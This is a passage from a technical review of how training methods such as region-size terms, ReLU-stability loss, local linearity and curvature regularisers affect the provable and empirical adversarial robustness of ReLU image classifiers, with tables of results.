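|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

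Adding the region term raised the proved radius in every row. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the radius almost doubled, but the average length of the attack's successful perturbations did not change. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, the attack succeeded with perturbations a third shorter on average. For that network, the true average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction lies between 0.31 and 1.30 without the region term and between 0.50 and 0.85 with it, so the term may have reduced robustness while making the remaining robustness easier to prove.

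On the traffic signs, by contrast, training with both terms improved average robustness. With ten hidden layers, the proved radius with both terms (0.64) is larger than the attack's radius with one term (0.48), and with one hidden layer the radii are 0.69 and 0.63. The gains are therefore real even if the attack missed closer adversarial examples. The loophole at (0.9, 0.5) may explain them, since without the region term a network can have a large d_D at its training examples and still have a decision boundary nearby.

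The region term can increase robustness, but it doesn't do so reliably. Croce and colleagues conclude only that the term is necessary for good lower bounds.

### Training neurons not to switch

Xiao and colleagues target verification more directly. During training, they penalise unstable neurons, which a verifier has to split into two cases. With l and u as the bounds on a neuron's pre-activation, as before, the product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one. The ReLU-stability loss adds up

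−tanh(1 + u·l)

over all neurons. The hyperbolic tangent makes the penalty smooth, so training can follow its gradient. A neuron with bounds 1 and 2 scores about −1. Neuron 2 of the seven-region network, whose bounds are −1.17 and 1.37 in the ball of radius 0.9 around (2, 1.9), scores 0.54.

This penalty depends on the scale of the weights, whereas d_B does not. If we divide neuron 2's incoming weights and bias by 10, its score drops to −0.75, although its boundary hasn't moved and it can still switch. Training can therefore achieve part of the possible reduction in the penalty without moving any boundary. In practice, though, the number of neurons that can switch did fall. With a fairly strong penalty, an MNIST network had 16% as many of these neurons as one trained without it, and a verifier was 65 times faster, while ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point.

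In their main comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained all the networks adversarially and encouraged sparse weights, but used the stability loss for only half of them. In each cell, the first figure is for training without the stability loss.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94%, 98.68% | 95.12%, 95.13% | 91.58%, 94.33% |
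| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75%, 97.33% | 91.64%, 92.05% | 77.99%, 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64%, 61.12% | 51.58%, 49.92% | 45.53%, 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69%, 40.45% | 31.28%, 26.78% | 7.09%, 20.27% |

In the first row, both networks were equally accurate under PGD, while proved accuracy was almost three points higher for the second. In the last row, proved accuracy nearly tripled, but accuracy under PGD fell by 4.5 points and ordinary accuracy by 10. Someone who needs a guarantee would choose the second network, though the first may well be more robust.

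Sparse weights, which give the solver fewer variables, mattered even more for verification. When the network had only adversarial training, the verifier proved 19% of the first 100 MNIST images robust, given an hour per image. After Xiao and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights and removed the smallest ones, it proved 89% of the full test set robust, given two minutes per image. So part of what makes robustness easier to prove does not directly involve where the network's regions are.

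### Larger regions without regard to the class

Explanations of a prediction often rely on the network's gradient at an input, and they are unreliable if a tiny change to the input changes that gradient. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) address this problem by enlarging the linear region around each example, because the gradient of each score is constant inside it.

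Their starting point is also d_B, the smallest value of |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖ over all neurons, where zⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j. This fraction is hard to optimise directly, since the minimum jumps from neuron to neuron and the gradient length in the denominator can approach zero. They separate its two parts, as a support vector machine does, and add to the loss λ times the average over neurons of

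‖∇zⱼ‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|).

The first term shrinks each neuron's gradient, and the second pushes its pre-activation to an absolute value of at least 1. Together they move the neuron's boundary away from the input. Shrinking the weights alone doesn't help much, because the pre-activation's absolute value would then fall below 1 and the second term would grow. The average may cover all neurons or only those with the largest penalties.

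The penalty depends on the gradient of every neuron, and computing these gradients one neuron at a time would be very slow. All neurons are affine within a region, so Lee and colleagues fix the on/off pattern and send one input per pixel, plus an input of zeros, through the resulting linear network. Subtracting the zero input's outputs from the others gives all the gradients without a backward pass. For large images they use a random sample of pixels. With three sampled pixels, an MNIST training step took a little over twice as long as usual.

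In four-layer MNIST networks, training for larger regions increased the median distance to the region's edge from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97%. These distances are about 15 and 50 times the original, but the larger one is still only a tenth of the ℓ2 radius of 0.3 at which Croce and colleagues test MNIST networks. Under plain training, each of the 10,000 test images occupied its own region. In the network with the largest regions, the images occupied 8,523 regions, some of which contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as ones and sevens.

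The effect was much weaker in a large network. In an 18-layer residual network trained to classify photographs into 256 categories, the largest change in gradient found near an image fell by only about 6% at the median. Accuracy stayed about the same.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, credits the methods of both Lee and colleagues and Croce and colleagues with improving robustness. The evidence doesn't show this for Lee and colleagues' method. They measured region size and the stability of gradients, and they point out that a stable gradient can be large, which helps an attacker. Their penalty also ignores the labels, so nothing in it moves the decision boundary away from an example.

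### Straightening the loss instead

Another group of methods penalises changes in slope and leaves the boundaries free to lie anywhere. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line within the allowed radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The change in loss under any allowed perturbation is then at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). The first term corresponds to the slope s in the safe radius m/(s + J), and the second to the change in slope J. The local linearity regulariser penalises both terms at the perturbation where the linear approximation to the loss is least accurate. Finding that perturbation takes fewer gradient steps than finding a good attack for adversarial training, which made training on ImageNet five times faster than adversarial training.

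These networks use the smooth activation softplus, so they have no linear regions to enlarge, yet they can reach competitive robustness. On CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 8/255, the accuracy of a wide residual network with this regulariser fell from 54.2% under the weakest attack to 51.1% under the strongest. The accuracy of the same architecture with adversarial training fell further, from 56.8% to 48.8%.

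*Robustness via Curvature Regularization and Vice Versa* penalises curvature, the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes. In a ReLU network the scores have no curvature inside a region, so the method compares gradients a finite distance h apart:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h².

The curvature is likely to be high in the direction z. If several region boundaries lie between x and x + hz, each contributes according to how much it changes the slope, so a boundary that barely bends the function contributes almost nothing, however close it is. Both versions of local complexity leave out this change in slope.

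The curvature penalty was designed to test whether lower curvature makes a network robust. Adversarial training lowers curvature, but this could be a side effect of something else that makes the network robust. Training with the penalty and without attacked images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though the penalty may also have changed the margins and slopes at the images.

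The paper's theory assumes that the loss is quadratic near the example. If two networks have the same loss and gradient at the example, the one with more curvature has a smaller guaranteed radius. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends this idea by using curvature bounds to compute certified radii, which training can then increase.

### What adversarial training does to regions

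Adversarial training does not directly optimise region size, but several measurements suggest that it enlarges regions near the data. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found significantly larger regions around data points after adversarial training, and no effect away from the data. A second method in the same paper, which limits how much the network can amplify a small change to a training image, had the same result. This method penalises slope, not region size, so larger regions can be a by-product of gentler slopes near the data.

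Counting linear pieces along a line gives a similar result. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that follows a line segment through the network layer by layer and finds every point where the affine map changes. Networks trained with PGD, or with a certified method called DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces than normally trained networks for the same change in input. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest only that this "perhaps contributes" to robustness. And as Gamba and colleagues showed, the number of pieces along a path can be unrelated to how much the function bends.

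*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) suggests one way boundaries could disappear. In adversarially trained networks, more of the feature maps (the grids of outputs that convolutional filters produce) are active at every position for every image in the dataset. A ReLU that is active for all the data acts as an affine function there, so its boundary must lie elsewhere.

These larger regions still seem too small for most proofs, since only 1% of images were certified for Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Adversarial training may reduce the number of boundaries near an image without removing all of them from the ball of allowed perturbations.

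The effect of adversarial training on the loss is easier to see. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization and Vice Versa*, a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack at 4/255 and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After 20 further epochs on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. One step is nearly as effective as twenty if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction, so the loss must have become much closer to linear within the allowed radius.

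Recent measurements complicate this account. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) study image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. They move an image in random directions and record the distance at which the encoder's response departs from its Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%. For ordinarily trained encoders, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is an average change of 1/255 per pixel. An attack at 8/255 can change each pixel by up to eight grey levels. Along the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive, the prediction failed at an even shorter distance.

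Adversarial training made the predicted response smaller but didn't extend the distance over which the prediction held. This need not contradict the older results. Departure from the prediction is measured relative to the predicted response, so if the slope halves and the distance stays the same, the change in slope at that distance roughly halves too. That would make both s and J smaller in the safe radius m/(s + J), so the network could be more robust without being linear over a larger area. The older studies also looked mainly at small classifiers and their loss, not at an encoder's output.

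### When single-step training breaks down

Failures of adversarial training show a link between linearity and robustness. To save time, some methods train on one-step attacks, which find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant within the radius. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

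At the same time, the gradient near each image became erratic. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the allowed radius, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Training had made the gradient at the image uninformative, which caused the one-step attack to fail, so the network then trained on perturbations that did little harm. Qin and colleagues observed a similar difference between training methods. The loss departed from a straight line by around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps, but by around 0.1 when it used four or more.

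Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where it is possible to identify the region boundaries responsible. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. On a clean image, its pre-activation was negative at most positions, but random noise made it positive at nearly half of them. Suppose such a filter is active at 1 of 100 positions, and noise activates it at 49 more. If all outgoing weights are equal, the alignment between its gradients on the clean and noisy images is 1/√(1 × 50) ≈ 0.14.

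These boundaries did damage because the filter's own weights and its outgoing weights had grown much larger than those of the other three filters. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. This restored most of the linearity, but we can't tell from alignment alone how much robustness returned. In deep networks, the damage could not be traced to individual filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with one-step attacks alone. The penalty ignores the length of the gradient, so it doesn't by itself make an attack harder. It keeps the one-step attack accurate, and training on the resulting adversarial examples makes the network more robust. Simply taking a smaller step, 7/255 instead of 8/255, and stopping training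 early gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.4% for the full step.

Researchers are less sure why the collapse starts. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, still described the cause as unclear, but attributed it to an imbalance between generating the attacks and fitting the network to them.

### Robust training since then

The methods for enlarging linear regions date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones tend to control other quantities. The method in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, a former leader on RobustBench, limits how much a network's output changes when its input changes. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* uses smooth layers to control curvature. Neither method aims to enlarge linear regions.

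Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 has risen. In 2019, it was 45.8% for MMR with adversarial training and 52.0% for convex-relaxation training. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% for a standard network. The competition compared verifiers, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from better training or whether larger regions contributed.

Region size can still matter indirectly. Interval bound propagation, a certified training method that followed the work of Xiao and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds for each layer. It trains the network so that its output bounds rule out a wrong class. A neuron that stays off throughout the allowed radius adds no uncertainty to these bounds. Training on them can therefore push region boundaries away from the data, even though the objective has no term for region size.
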